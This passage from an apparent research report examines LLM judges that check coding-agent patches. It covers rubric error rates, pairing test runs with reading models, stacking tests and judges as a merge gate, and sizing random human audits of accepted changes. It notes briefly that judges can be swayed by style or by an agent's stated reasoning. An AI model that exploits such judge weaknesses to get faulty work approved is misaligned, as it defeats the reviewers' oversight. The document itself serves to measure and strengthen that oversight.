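The human corrections mainly stopped the judge from rejecting valid patches. It accepted three more invalid patches than with the draft. The raters had at first disagreed on 14 of the 22 invalid patches it accepted. On the 81 patches where the raters agreed from the start, it accepted 17% of the invalid patches and rejected 6% of the valid ones.

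With the corrected rubrics, the judge rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed the test, or 43.5%. Some rejections were mistakes, including five that cited compilation errors in patches that had compiled and passed, because the rubric required a dependency the patches didn't need. At the error rates measured on the 115 patches, about 14 of the 219 rejected patches would be valid. But the judge also misses invalid patches, and the pass-rate correction suggests that about 59% of the 504 were invalid, more than the 43.5% it rejected.

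"Invalid" here covers more than broken code. About 61% of the rejections were for breaking a rubric requirement, which could concern coding style or memory management, and 27% were for failing to fix the underlying cause. The raters used the same rubrics as the judge, so a flawed rubric could mislead both.

Each rubric requires work from two developers and, in this design, an official fix. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how long the editing took. The effort makes sense when a team judges many patches for the same bug, as in a benchmark or in training. A new pull request has no official fix, but developers could write down the requirements before the coding model starts.

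### Running the code as well as reading it

Running a patch gives the judge facts that the text alone may not reveal. But according to *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, each task may need its own working environment, and the tests may not distinguish between candidates. A judge that only reads is easier to set up, but style can sway it.

*R2E-Gym* (2025) chose among a coding agent's patches for SWE-bench Verified issues by running tests and breaking ties with a reading model's continuous score. With either method alone, the share of issues solved levelled off at about 43% as the agent wrote more patches. The combination reached 51% with 26 patches per issue. Tests often couldn't separate the candidates, and the reading model's score sometimes depended more on the agent's stated reasoning than on its patch, so each method could make up for some of the other's weakness.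 The gain in correct patches may be smaller, because the benchmark's own tests decided which issues counted as solved.

A model that decides whether to merge a patch must do more than rank candidates well, because if all the candidates for an issue are wrong, it can rank them perfectly and still approve one. *SWE-RM* (2025) points out that earlier work on models that read patches had concentrated on picking the best candidate. It also matters how accurately a model classifies patches as correct or incorrect, and whether its scores match the real chance that a patch is correct.

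SWE-bench figures give a rough idea of what a gate could gain by requiring a patch to pass both the tests and the judge. The original tests accepted an estimated 36% of wrong patches, and Opus at high effort accepted 45% of the wrong Django patches that had passed such tests. Together they would accept about 16% of wrong patches. The two rates can be multiplied because Opus's was measured only on patches that had passed the tests, although the first rate covers the whole benchmark and the second only Django. The gate would also reject more correct patches than the tests alone. If the tests reject 10% of correct patches and the judge rejects 6% of the rest, the gate would reject about 15%.

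### Reading a random sample of accepted changes

None of these repairs shows how many faults the judge misses in the team's own current work. To find out, people have to read some of the changes it accepted. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a production judge of AI agents that handle transactions. That judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault, and a judge that misses so many can report almost no problems whether faults are rare or common.

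Suppose a team receives 10,000 changes, of which the invented judge accepts 9,275 and rejects 725. People read a random 300 of the accepted changes and find that eight are wrong, then read a random 100 of the rejected ones and find that 34 are wrong. Scaled up, that means the judge accepted about 247 wrong changes and rejected about 247, so *m* is about 50%. Because the accepted sample contained only eight wrong changes, the true value could be anywhere from about 30% to 66%. That range is wide, but it is enough to rule out a judge that accepts 90% of wrong changes. If each change takes 20 minutes to read, the audit takes about 133 hours.

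Even if none of 300 accepted changes had faults, up to about 1% of all accepted changes, or about 93 of the 9,275, could still be wrong.

The team can find more faults by also having a person read accepted changes that look risky, such as those about which a reviewer raised a specific concern. The gate currently ignores these concerns. In the Django experiment, Shen and colleagues found that the reviewers had fully or partly described the defect behind the failing test in 175 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch. The amount of extra reading depends on how often the reviewers raise similar concerns about correct patches. The random sample is still necessary because the reviewer raised no concern in more than a third of the reviews that accepted a wrong patch.

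If human readers wrongly flag 5% of the correct changes in the sample of 300, they will report about 15 false problems alongside the eight real ones, so a second person should check every change the first one flags. Neither person should know the judge's verdict. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people's answers toward the judge's. If that happens here, the audit will miss the faults that the judge missed and underestimate *m*.
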